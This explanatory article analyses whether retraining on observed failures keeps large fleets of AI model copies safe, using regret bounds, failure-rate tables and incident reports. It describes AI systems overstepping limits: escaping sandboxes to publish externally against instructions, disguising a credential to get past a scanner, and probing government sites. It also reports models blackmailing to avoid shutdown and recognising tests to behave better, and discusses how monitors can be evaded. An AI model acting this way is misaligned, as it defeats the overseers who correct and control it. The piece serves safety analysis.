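# Keeping many copies of an AI model safe by retraining on observed failures

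## Correcting a model that runs in many copies

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces these numbers, which are stored in a file. A company with the file and enough computers can run the model a thousand times at once, and each running instance is a copy. Copies start from the same weights, but they may have different instructions, keep different memories of what they have done and, in some arrangements, go through different further training. All the copies running at a given time form a fleet, and N is the number of copies in it. A fleet that controls something important, such as a company's computer systems, is a controlling system.

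Some AI companies already plan to work with large fleets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4", and summed up step 4 as "Hundreds to thousands of agents run; you steer by intent and monitor by exception." An agent here is a copy that acts on its own, for instance by running programs or using websites. Monitoring by exception means that people look at its work only when something draws their attention to it.

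The common way to keep many copies of a model safe is to watch them for failures, retrain the model on those failures and keep running it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the general strategy "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages of increasing scope, looks for problems at each stage through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults, and then adds safety measures for the problems found. The paper recommends this for most risks of a new technology, but not for harms severe enough to injure humanity as a whole.

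A failure is a single occasion on which a copy does something its developers or operators judge unacceptable. For example, a copy assigned to tidy a database might delete a table that nobody told it to touch. A failure mode is a repeatable kind of failure with a common cause. If copies tend to delete tables that look unused, those deletions belong to one failure mode. A failure mode occurs at some rate p per copy per unit of time. At p = 0.01 per day, one copy deletes a table about once in a hundred days, and its owner may never notice a pattern, while a fleet of 1,000 copies deletes about ten a day. A correction is a change to the model meant to remove a failure mode after someone has observed it.

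The correction is usually retraining, a further round of the process that produced the weights. Shah and colleagues describe two standard forms. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of the behaviour they want, and training shifts the weights towards producing similar outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the first model's weights towards outputs that score well. People find it easier to rate an output than to write a good one, so reinforcement learning often takes less work, but both methods need someone who can tell a good output from a bad one.

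### Supervising more work than people can check

When a capable model runs in many copies, it becomes difficult to tell good work from bad. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI whose work is too much, or too hard, for people to check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions, the first stressing the amount of work and the second its difficulty. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others defined scalable oversight as making effective use of limited human supervision in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem both to agents that work too fast for people to check and to agents whose work those people lack the knowledge to judge.

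Most proposed methods use AI to help with the checking. Shah and colleagues, who prefer the name "amplified oversight", give the example of a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but a second model trained to find flaws can point to a few lines, and a lawyer can quickly judge whether they are really flawed. In a version called debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's outputs for a human judge, in the hope that each will expose what the other has glossed over.

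Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output can overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece exceeds what an expert could understand, and this is likely to happen with a thousand copies doing ordinary work. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. The evidence for these methods is thin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it premature to rank the methods for agents in real use. For now, anyone running a fleet should assume that no competent person will review a good part of what the copies do.

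### The correction cycle

The cycle begins when a copy fails, and it continues only if the failure is noticed by a user, an outsider who suffers the damage, or a monitoring program. Shah and colleagues suggest monitoring in layers: a program that needs little compute reads everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable program that needs more. The observed fraction, q, is the chance that a failure is noticed and recognised as a failure. Recognition can go wrong even when someone notices the event. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in the middle of training got round network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's review then found earlier cases of the same kind, including some in which the company had seen an alert and misread it, according to Mediafax's Romanian-language article *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate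 modele AI*. The agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, and reviewers took this as a sign that it had failed to get out, although its requests had reached outside services. Such a case lowers q as much as it would have if there had been no alert.

Developers can also notice a failure long after it happens. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026, and that OpenAI identified the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity.

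The next step is to diagnose the failure. The copy might have deleted the table because of a badly worded instruction, a wrong note in its memory, permissions that should never have allowed deletion, or a disposition in the weights that every copy has. Each cause needs a different repair, and one failure is often not enough to identify the cause. An easy test is to put fresh copies, with empty memories, into the same situation and count how many delete the table.

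If the weights are at fault, the developers build training material from the situation in which the failure occurred, variants of that situation, and examples or ratings that mark the right behaviour. After retraining, they check at a minimum that the new version behaves properly where the old one failed and has not become worse at anything else. It is harder to establish whether the repair holds in situations outside the test. It also matters who does the testing. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes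 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Finally, the operator moves the running copies to the new weights and returns them to work. Some copies still carry the old fault until all have been moved, so the correction delay L runs from the first observation of a failure mode to its removal from the last copy. Much of this delay can come from slow human responses. In the September incident, Mediafax reports, OpenAI's monitoring system caught the agent about 15 minutes after it had reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. That was the time needed to halt one run, before diagnosis and retraining.

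### One copy, all copies, or none

Developers can correct a failure in three ways. They can change only the copy that failed, by editing its memory, its instructions or, if it has a separate set, its weights. They can update the weights that all copies share. Or they can withdraw the version, which takes every copy of it out of service.

The choice between correcting individual copies and updating their shared weights matters far more in a large fleet than in a small one. Suppose that all N copies have the same fault, and that each failure has the same chance q of being observed. On average, a copy will have failed 1/q times by the time developers catch it. If they correct only the copies they catch, the fleet produces about N/q failures before it is free of the fault. If they instead update the shared weights after the first observed failure, and the update works, the fleet produces about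 1/q failures. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.2, the first approach results in about 5,000 failures and the second in about 5.

| Copies (N) | Observed fraction (q) | Failures if only observed offenders are corrected (N/q) | Failures if a shared update works (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 500,000 | 5 |

The last column does not depend on N because a bigger fleet fails more often but its first observed failure comes sooner. At the database example's rate of p = 0.01 per day, a thousand copies produce ten failures a day and somebody notices two of them, so the first observed failure arrives after about half a day. A particular copy runs for 500 days on average before its first observed failure, and a developer who corrects copies one at a time would wait about ten years for the last of the thousand.

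Even that result overstates how well copy-by-copy correction works, because it assumes that copies last. Many last only for a single job, and each replacement starts from the shared weights, which still have the fault. If copies last a day on average, then with these values of p and q more than 99 per cent of them have the fault at any moment, however long the developers keep correcting the ones they catch.

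The figure of 5 is for an instantaneous update, so it excludes the N × p × L failures that occur on average during the correction delay. It also applies only if the fault is in the shared weights. If the cause is a wrong note in one copy's memory, the sensible repair is to delete the note. Retraining the whole fleet would risk new side effects in the N − 1 sound copies.

Developers can withdraw a version without first understanding its fault. But they lose everything useful the copies were doing, and the successor may well have the same fault if they train it in the same way. OpenAI has withdrawn a model at least twice. In July 2026, during an internal test of their ability to attack computer systems, several of its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of them was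 a research prototype never meant for release, and that it had since deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted researchers' access to it. After the September incident, according to Mediafax, OpenAI said that it would start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The fullest public account of one round of the cycle is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI tested the model before letting a limited group of staff use it under monitoring, but during that use the model behaved in ways the tests had not revealed.

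One of these happened on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions allowed it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its environment was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and published the result. Earlier models had given up when they met the same block.

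On another occasion, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them although they were private. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and gave this purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that controls which approve or block single actions are not enough for a model that runs for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

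OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It also retrained the model, having found that its models grew worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and the retrained model kept to its instructions for longer. It added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more ways to intervene. The retraining updated the weights that all copies share, and the monitor and user controls added a second layer of protection outside those weights.

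To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

This is about as good a run of the cycle as anyone has described in public, but the description is OpenAI's own, and the company didn't publish how many copies ran, how many failures there were, or what share the monitor caught. The label "low severity" is also somewhat doubtful, since one of the missed cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The correction changed the model but didn't undo what the model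 had done. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those came from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had picked up the idea and credited it. This was harmless, even welcome, because the idea was a trick for training small models, but a leaked password would have spread just as easily.

A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It said it had left the new deployment safeguards off in that test because the test was meant to measure what the models could do in an attack. A monitor outside the weights protects only the copies it is attached to, so the people running many copies have to know which ones are monitored.

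When OpenAI halted training in September, for the second time in three months, it said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The Straits Times reported that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access.

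The long-running model was in limited use, with people nearby who could stop it. A controlling system may have thousands of copies running things that its owners cannot easily take back. Does the cycle of observing failures and retraining keep such a system safe as the number of copies, N, grows? With ten times as many copies, there are ten times as many failures a day, but the first observed failure also comes ten times sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a single failure can do, how many failures go unseen, whether retraining removes failures, how quickly new ones arrive, and whether the copies fail separately or together.

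## When correction after the fact is enough

The fleet in the database example deletes ten tables a day. If an engineer needs an hour to restore each one, the owner loses ten hours of work a day until the developers retrain the model. If the retraining works, the losses stop without anyone having had to foresee the fault. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, turned this idea into a mathematical argument that is still the strongest case for correcting a model after it fails.

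Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate every odd situation a copy might meet, because they can train on the situations that do come up. When the work changes, the model may do badly until retraining catches up, but this does little harm because each decision matters little.

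Even copies that do dull daily work would fail the low-stakes condition if they could quickly corrupt the training process, or take money or computers out of human control, because a few of their decisions would then matter a great deal. Christiano assumed low stakes so that he could study how to give training the right target without also having to solve the problem of rare disasters. He didn't claim that AI systems will only ever work in low-stakes settings. He also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because if people can't tell which decisions are bad, things can go wrong in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

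### From single decisions to a total loss

In Christiano's formal version, a model makes T decisions in sequence. He writes Uₜ(y) for the value people can expect if the model makes decision y at step t and a well-behaved model makes every later decision. Here h (his ρ) is the most that one decision can change this value, and K (his k) is the delay, counted in decisions, so developers can train on everything up to step t in time for step t + K. The regret is the total loss compared with a well-behaved model facing the same decisions. Christiano aims for a regret of O(hK√T), which means at most some fixed multiple of hK√T.

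The definition of U does most of the work. Take three decisions, and write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for what the model does and a₁, a₂ and a₃ for what a well-behaved model would do. With good behaviour throughout, people would get U₁(a₁). They actually get U₃(y₃), so the regret is U₁(a₁) − U₃(y₃). But U₁(y₁) already assumes good behaviour from the second step on, so it equals U₂(a₂), and in the same way U₂(y₂) equals U₃(a₃). The regret can therefore be split into one loss per decision:

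regret = (U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)) + (U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)) + (U₃(a₃) − U₃(y₃))

Everything between the first term and the last cancels. For example, good behaviour throughout might be worth 100, with a bad first decision lowering the prospect to 97, a good second one leaving it there and a bad third one lowering it to 95. The losses are then 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the regret of 5. The terms cancel this way for any T. Even if a decision's effects take months to unfold, the whole loss is counted at the step where the model made the decision, and no single term can exceed h.

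This turns a question about the long-run effects of an AI system into the question of how much a learner loses when it makes a series of decisions and adjusts after each one, which mathematicians have studied for decades as online learning. The usual method of adjustment is stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. The step size is a compromise, because large steps make the learner overreact to each case and small steps slow its improvement. With the best step size, and with feedback before the next decision (K = 1), the regret is of order h√T. After a million decisions that is about 1,000h in total, or 0.001h per decision, and this average keeps shrinking as the system runs.

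Christiano acknowledges that the proof covers only convex losses, which roughly have a single valley, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses aren't convex, and for them he offers a plausibility argument. If gradient descent misses the best weights, it handicaps the well-behaved model as much as the badly behaved one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this, and said he would change his mind if others were not. Under this comparison, low regret gives little assurance if training can't find a well-behaved model at all.

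Christiano also assumes that developers can work out what each decision was worth, which nobody can do exactly when the consequences take years. He points out that they don't have to judge every decision. They can review a random share, which multiplies the regret bound by at most one over that share, so reviewing a tenth of the decisions makes the bound at most ten times larger. Random selection is important because if reviewers systematically miss one kind of failure, training never accounts for it, and multiplying the bound by any factor doesn't correct for that.

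### Adding the number of copies

Christiano does not say what happens when the decisions come from many copies at once. The calculation that follows is this reference's own arithmetic.

Suppose a fleet of N copies runs for D days, each copy makes d decisions a day, and a correction takes L days. The fleet makes K = N × d × L decisions while developers prepare the correction, and T = N × d × D decisions in total. Strictly, L should be measured from the decision itself, not from when somebody notices it, so it would include the 54 days before OpenAI identified the health-portal intrusion.

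Divide Christiano's hK√T by T, and the bound on the average loss per decision is hL√(Nd/D). It grows with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many copies means a bound ten times as high. Take 100 decisions per copy a day, a delay of a week and a period of 700 days. For 10 copies the bound is 8.4h per decision, and for 1,000 copies it is 84h. But no decision can lose more than h in the first place, so in both cases the bound says nothing. It would fall below h only if the whole fleet made fewer than about 14 decisions a day, or if the 10 copies kept going for some 134 years. (These figures set the unknown constant in front of each bound to 1.)

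Christiano's goal is loose, however, and research on online learning with delayed feedback gives much better bounds. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a 2002 trick by Weinberger and Ordentlich, which uses K + 1 separate learners that take turns. Each learner receives the result of its previous decision before its next turn. It makes T/(K + 1) decisions and has a regret of about h√(T/(K + 1)), so the learners' total regret is about h√((K + 1)T). The result requires only that T be greater than K, which is true of any fleet that runs for longer than its correction delay.

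A single learner that updates whenever a result comes in can do as well as 7,001 separate models, which no company would train to run ten copies. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, prove this for convex losses, even when the delays vary and are not known in advance. They also restate the matching lower bound, which is that with a fixed delay, no method can guarantee regret of smaller order than √((K + 1)T). Francesco Orabona derives the same rate for a standard family of algorithms in his textbook *Online Learning* (2019).

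Dividing h√(KT) by T gives h√(K/T) per decision. The number of copies cancels out of K/T, which leaves h√(L/D). In the example, this is 0.1h whether 10 copies are running or 1,000.

| Copies (N) | Decisions during the delay (K) | All decisions (T) | Christiano's bound per decision | Delayed-feedback bound per decision | Delayed-feedback bound in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 700,000 | 8.4h | 0.1h | 70,000h |
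| 1,000 | 700,000 | 70,000,000 | 84h | 0.1h | 7,000,000h |

The average decision doesn't get worse as the fleet grows, which is good news for anyone who relies on observing and retraining. If the fleet's useful work grows in proportion to N, the losses remain the same share of it. The total harm still grows with N. If the worst decision costs 10 dollars, the ceiling is 1,000 dollars a day for 10 copies and 100,000 dollars a day for 1,000. A company may accept this because its earnings have presumably grown too, but outsiders who bear the damage without sharing the earnings have less reason to.

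A thousand copies collect a hundred times as much experience as ten, but in the worst case their average loss is no lower. Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009), in *Slow Learners are Fast*, construct this worst case by sending the learner a run of identical cases, as long as the delay, so that it cannot respond to the first before the last has arrived. Something similar could easily happen to a fleet if a supplier changed the layout of its invoices on a Monday and every copy misread them until the new weights arrived a week later. A thousand copies would make 700,000 decisions in that week and learn only one lesson from them. Langford and colleagues note that real data often come in such bunches, with emails and search terms following holidays and political events.

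Delay does far less damage when the cases arrive more evenly. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret when the sequence of cases can be anything, but only adds to it when the cases are independent draws from a fixed mix. The extra regret is then of order hK, incurred once, on the decisions made before the first lessons arrive. Per decision that is hL/D, or 0.01h in the example, a tenth of the worst-case figure. A fleet doing steady, varied work should come closer to 0.01h, and a fleet whose work changes all at once closer to 0.1h.

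The kind of feedback also matters, because after a failure developers often learn how bad the copy's action was but not how the alternatives would have turned out. This is not a serious obstacle for a learner that chooses from a short list of actions. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) reports upper and lower bounds for that case, and the part due to delay again grows as √(KT), apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. For a learner that adjusts many numbers and sees only the resulting loss, the bound from Ryabchenko and colleagues has a second term, T^(3/4) × √m, where m is how many numbers the learner adjusts. With a billion weights, because of that term alone, the bound guarantees nothing until the fleet has made about a billion billion decisions. Developers who fine-tune a language model have richer feedback and start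 from a model that already behaves well in most respects, so this figure does not predict how many decisions they would need. But the second term does mean that nobody can take 0.1h as a guarantee for a real fleet. The theory supports the claim that a larger number of copies is not, by itself, a reason for correction to stop working.

### Failures of which one is too many

In all these bounds, h is the harm of the worst decision a copy could make, however rarely it makes it. If the worst outcome is having to restore a table, which costs 200 dollars, then h is 200 dollars. If the same copy could also wipe out the company's only customer records, h is whatever those records are worth, and a harm of 0.1h per decision is no longer acceptable.

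The harm an action does also depends on what the other copies have already done. Suppose a company keeps three backups and three copies of the model each delete one. The first two deletions do almost no harm, but after the third, everything is lost. An operator who assesses each action on its own will conclude that no copy can do much harm. But under Christiano's definition, the third deletion counts as the whole loss, so h is enormous. To set h correctly, an operator has to consider every state the copies could reach together before a correction arrives.

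When even one occurrence of a failure would be unacceptable, the relevant quantity is the chance that it happens at all, not the average loss. If a failure mode occurs at a rate p per copy per day, and copies fail independently, the chance of at least one occurrence among N copies over d days is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × d). A rate of one in a million is reassuring when the fleet is small.

| Copies (N) | Copy-days in 30 days | Chance of at least one failure at p = 1 in a million | Average wait for the first failure |
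|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 27 years |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 26% | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 95% | 10 days |

That formula includes neither the correction delay L nor the observed fraction q. Faster retraining and better monitoring of completed actions make a second failure less likely, but they can't prevent the first. A larger fleet finds the failure mode sooner, but that is no advantage here, because the fleet finds it by causing the disaster.

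A trial run doesn't help much either. An operator who tries out 100 copies for a month before starting 100,000 has a 99.7 per cent chance of never seeing this failure, and will then probably meet it within a month of the full launch. A trial with no failures usually can't show that the failure rate is as low as the operator would like. The calculation also leaves out failures that need many copies to act together, which a small trial could not produce.

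Correction can still reduce the chance of a first disaster if the failure mode appears in a harmless form beforehand. For example, a copy might try to delete a backup but lack permission. OpenAI got a harmless warning of this kind when its long-running model's shutdown command timed out. Developers can treat such an attempt as a failure and retrain on it before any damage occurs. They have nothing to train on if the failure mode gives no warning or if they misread the warning.

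### Whether the first critical try must succeed

Researchers have argued for years about whether humanity can learn to control very capable AI by making mistakes and correcting them, which is the same question on a much larger scale. The pessimistic case comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks enough trial and error would probably work, and in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he says none of the difficulties he lists is beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he worries that people are not on course to solve them "on the first critical try". He means the first time an AI operates at a level where, if it is badly aligned, it kills everyone, including the people who would have observed the failure and retrained the model.

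Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has more confidence in repeated correction. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated on programming tests, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Over six months of 2025, each new release did better than the last. To reduce blackmail and other harmful acts by models working as agents, the company added some written examples and reinforcement learning tasks, and some synthetic data for the model that scores outputs. Leike reports that this misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. He expects a gradual transition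 to AI that does alignment research by itself, so he thinks developers can improve their safeguards along with their models.

These are a company's measurements of its own models, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Leike's team found some of this in Claude Opus 4.5. After they removed the training data responsible for much of it, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, which makes his account more credible. But he was writing in January 2026, about failures that people could still recognise by reading a transcript. He calls this alignment "on easy mode" and says that supervising AI whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

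According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He goes further than Leike, arguing that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK" because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. He thinks models cost too much to build and improve too slowly during training for that to happen, and that progress so far has been too smooth. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he calls himself "fairly convinced" but not fully, and invites readers to attack the weak points in his argument.

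Smooth progress doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because a small increase in an AI's ability can produce a large change in what it has to gain. An AI that wants to take control has a reason to behave well while it can't succeed, but loses that reason once it can. Similarly, if you put a colleague in charge of a small town where the residents could still throw him out, his good behaviour would tell you little about whether he would be a safe dictator with an army.

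In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano, whose low-stakes argument supports the optimists, agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. But he denies that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the second claim as if it followed from the first. A model's behavior when it has little power may be a poor test of what it would do with a lot. But if its power grows in stages, it will have to hide its intentions perfectly at each one, which is unlikely for a model that makes mistakes in everything else it does. People will more likely see a series of increasingly large failures, and safety will depend on how they respond.

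Pessimists have an answer to this too, and it should worry anyone who runs many copies of a model. A company sees a failure bad enough to hurt its product, finds a fix that makes it rarer without removing the cause, and goes back to work with a more capable model. After several rounds, the remaining failures are the ones its monitoring doesn't catch, so the repeated fixes have made the problem harder to see.

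An AI could also put itself beyond correction without taking over anything. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has argued to Garriga-Alonso that because companies use each model to help build the next, a badly aligned model could arrange for its successor to share its aims and leave the rest to that successor. Garriga-Alonso replies that people would have plenty of time to examine the model's research with help from an earlier, trusted model, and that he would expect signs of sabotage in its written reasoning or internal workings. Hubinger is less sure about the written reasoning, because reversing one sign in the code may be enough to spoil an experiment. He doesn't think today's models are secretly hostile, but he expects the problem to become much harder once models are more capable than the people checking them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood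 Research, likewise told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that point.

No experiment so far can show how similar the failures before the critical try are to a failure on that try, because nobody has been through it. The optimists have been right more often about present models, whose failures have mostly been visible and correctable. I would not conclude from this that they are right about models that people can't check, and Leike doesn't either.

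The same problem already exists on a small scale in any fleet whose copies can access their own monitoring, so an operator doesn't have to wait for the answer. Christiano describes the hard case as a model that, in a new situation, fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. A model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to do this. Agents at OpenAI could have used the weakness that METR and Redwood Research found there to escape monitoring. For a company with such a weakness, the first critical try comes when a copy has both a reason and an opportunity to use it.

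### A test for a given deployment

An operator can start from what the copies are able to do, given their permissions and the passwords they can find, and pay less attention to their instructions. For each kind of action, the operator should ask how hard it would be to undo if other copies had already been doing the same thing for as long as it takes to correct them. Actions that would be impossible or too hard to undo go on a separate list. Actions that would disable the logs, the monitoring, the off switch or the retraining itself also go on that list, even if they do no other damage.

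The remaining actions are the low-stakes part of the deployment. For these, the operator should calculate h × N × d × L, the damage if every decision during the correction delay were as bad as possible. If the company could pay that amount, correction after the fact is enough, as long as reviewers can recognise a bad decision when they see one. If it could not, limiting actions often helps more than improving the model. For the thousand copies that tidy databases, with a cost of 200 dollars to restore a table and a delay of a week, the ceiling is 140 million dollars, although the known failure mode costs only about 14,000 dollars a week. If the database allows at most 20 deletions a day from the whole fleet, the ceiling for deletions falls to 28,000 dollars.

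For each action on the separate list, the operator has to choose an acceptable chance that it happens even once and divide that chance by the number of copy-days. A 1 per cent chance over a year with 1,000 copies requires a rate of about one in 36 million per copy-day. With 100,000 copies, the rate has to be a hundred times lower. If the operator can't produce evidence that the rate is that low, retraining after failures is not enough for that action, and the copies should not be able to take it without approval from something they don't control.

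Whether correction after the fact is enough often depends on a single permission. If the copies can't reach the backups, the fleet that deletes ten tables a day is an expensive nuisance, and its developers can take their time retraining it. But if the copies' password also opens the backup store, the same fault could destroy all the company's records before anyone has begun to collect training data.

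## Finding failures and estimating the unseen ones

The number of failures people notice in a fleet means little without an estimate of how many they miss. If reviewers report five failures a week, the fleet may be producing six or five hundred. Each search method misses some kinds of failure more than others, so an operator has to know how reviewers found the failures before drawing conclusions from their reports.

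### Where reports of failures come from

People can read a random sample of the copies' decisions, which gives a fair picture of common failures but finds rare ones slowly. Suppose the thousand copies that tidy databases make 100 decisions a day each, and ten of those 100,000 decisions wrongly delete a table. A reviewer who reads 200 random decisions a day will find a deletion about once every 50 days, and a team of ten such reviewers will find one about every five days.

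The reviewer also has to recognise the failure. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures in working AI systems look so much like ordinary operation that people overlook them and come to treat them as normal. Some build up over many decisions, and a reviewer who reads those decisions one at a time sees nothing wrong. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how common such failures are.

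Users see much more of the copies' work than any reviewer, and they report failures that cause them trouble. But they check less as they get used to good results. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Users also have little reason to complain when a copy breaks a rule to finish their task.

AI reviewers can read every output a model produces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). They were aimed at completing the user's task, so many users would never have reported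 them. In a fleet that produces 100,000 completions a day, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean ten a day.

The same monitoring found no malicious actions, no deliberate underperformance and no evasion of oversight. The last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count would not include a copy that had successfully evaded the monitor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, raises two related problems. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. The AI evaluators also come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement with one another may only reflect assumptions they share with it. The critique argues that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

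Developers also search for failures before release, for example with the automated audits that Leike described. An audit can put a model into situations that ordinary use might not produce for months. But these situations are artificial. According to EleutherAI, a research organisation that has modelled the race between AI misbehaviour and oversight, Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research runs, but in only a fraction of a per cent when the scenarios were more natural.

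A model may also behave better in an audit because it recognises the test, as Leike's team found. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The model then cooperated with misuse and followed harmful standing instructions somewhat more often, though the effect on other tests was limited.

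A more aggressive approach is to train an AI to search for failures. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes "investigator agents" at the research organisation Transluce, which are trained with reinforcement learning to construct situations where a model shows a specified behaviour. One of them found a conversation in which a model advised a distressed user to injure themselves. This proves that the failure can happen, but it doesn't give the rate p, because nobody knows how often real users would create that situation. Schwettmann suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data where available, and otherwise building realistic simulated users.

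### Measuring how much the reviewers miss

An operator can estimate the observed fraction q by planting failures. Suppose engineers add 100 known failures to the records under review without warning the reviewers, who report 40 of them. Then q is about 0.4, with a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points. The planted failures should go through the whole process, including the person who decides what an alert means, because OpenAI's staff had seen alerts about some earlier incidents and misread them.

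Engineers can only plant failures they have thought of, and reviewers are probably better at spotting those than new ones, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low. It also depends heavily on what the reviewers can see. EleutherAI reports that in tests, monitors caught between about 30 and 90 per cent of agents hiding a side task, depending on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, use extra computing power or ask follow-up questions.

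The other common method uses two reviewers who check the same sample without consulting each other, and it needs no planted failures. Suppose Anna finds 40 failures, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Anna found 20 of Ben's 30, so she seems to catch about two thirds of the failures in the sample. If her 40 are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. Together they found 50 different failures, so they missed about ten, and their joint q is 50/60, or 0.83.

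This works only if a failure that Anna misses is no harder than average for Ben to find. Suppose the sample also contains 60 failures that neither of them can recognise. The true total is then 120 and the true q is 0.42, but the two lists do not change, so the calculation still gives 0.83. Two copies of one model would be a particularly poor pair of reviewers. A person and a model would be better, as would two monitors, one that reads the copies' reasoning and one that sees only their actions.

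### Old models under newer audits

Repeated audits of old models give some evidence that developers miss a good deal of misbehaviour. The system card for each new Anthropic model also gives audit scores for several earlier models, including a score for "misaligned behaviour" from 1 to 10, where lower is better. EleutherAI followed individual models from one card to the next and found that their scores tended to get worse, although the models had not changed. The natural explanation is that newer audits bring out misbehaviour that older audits missed.

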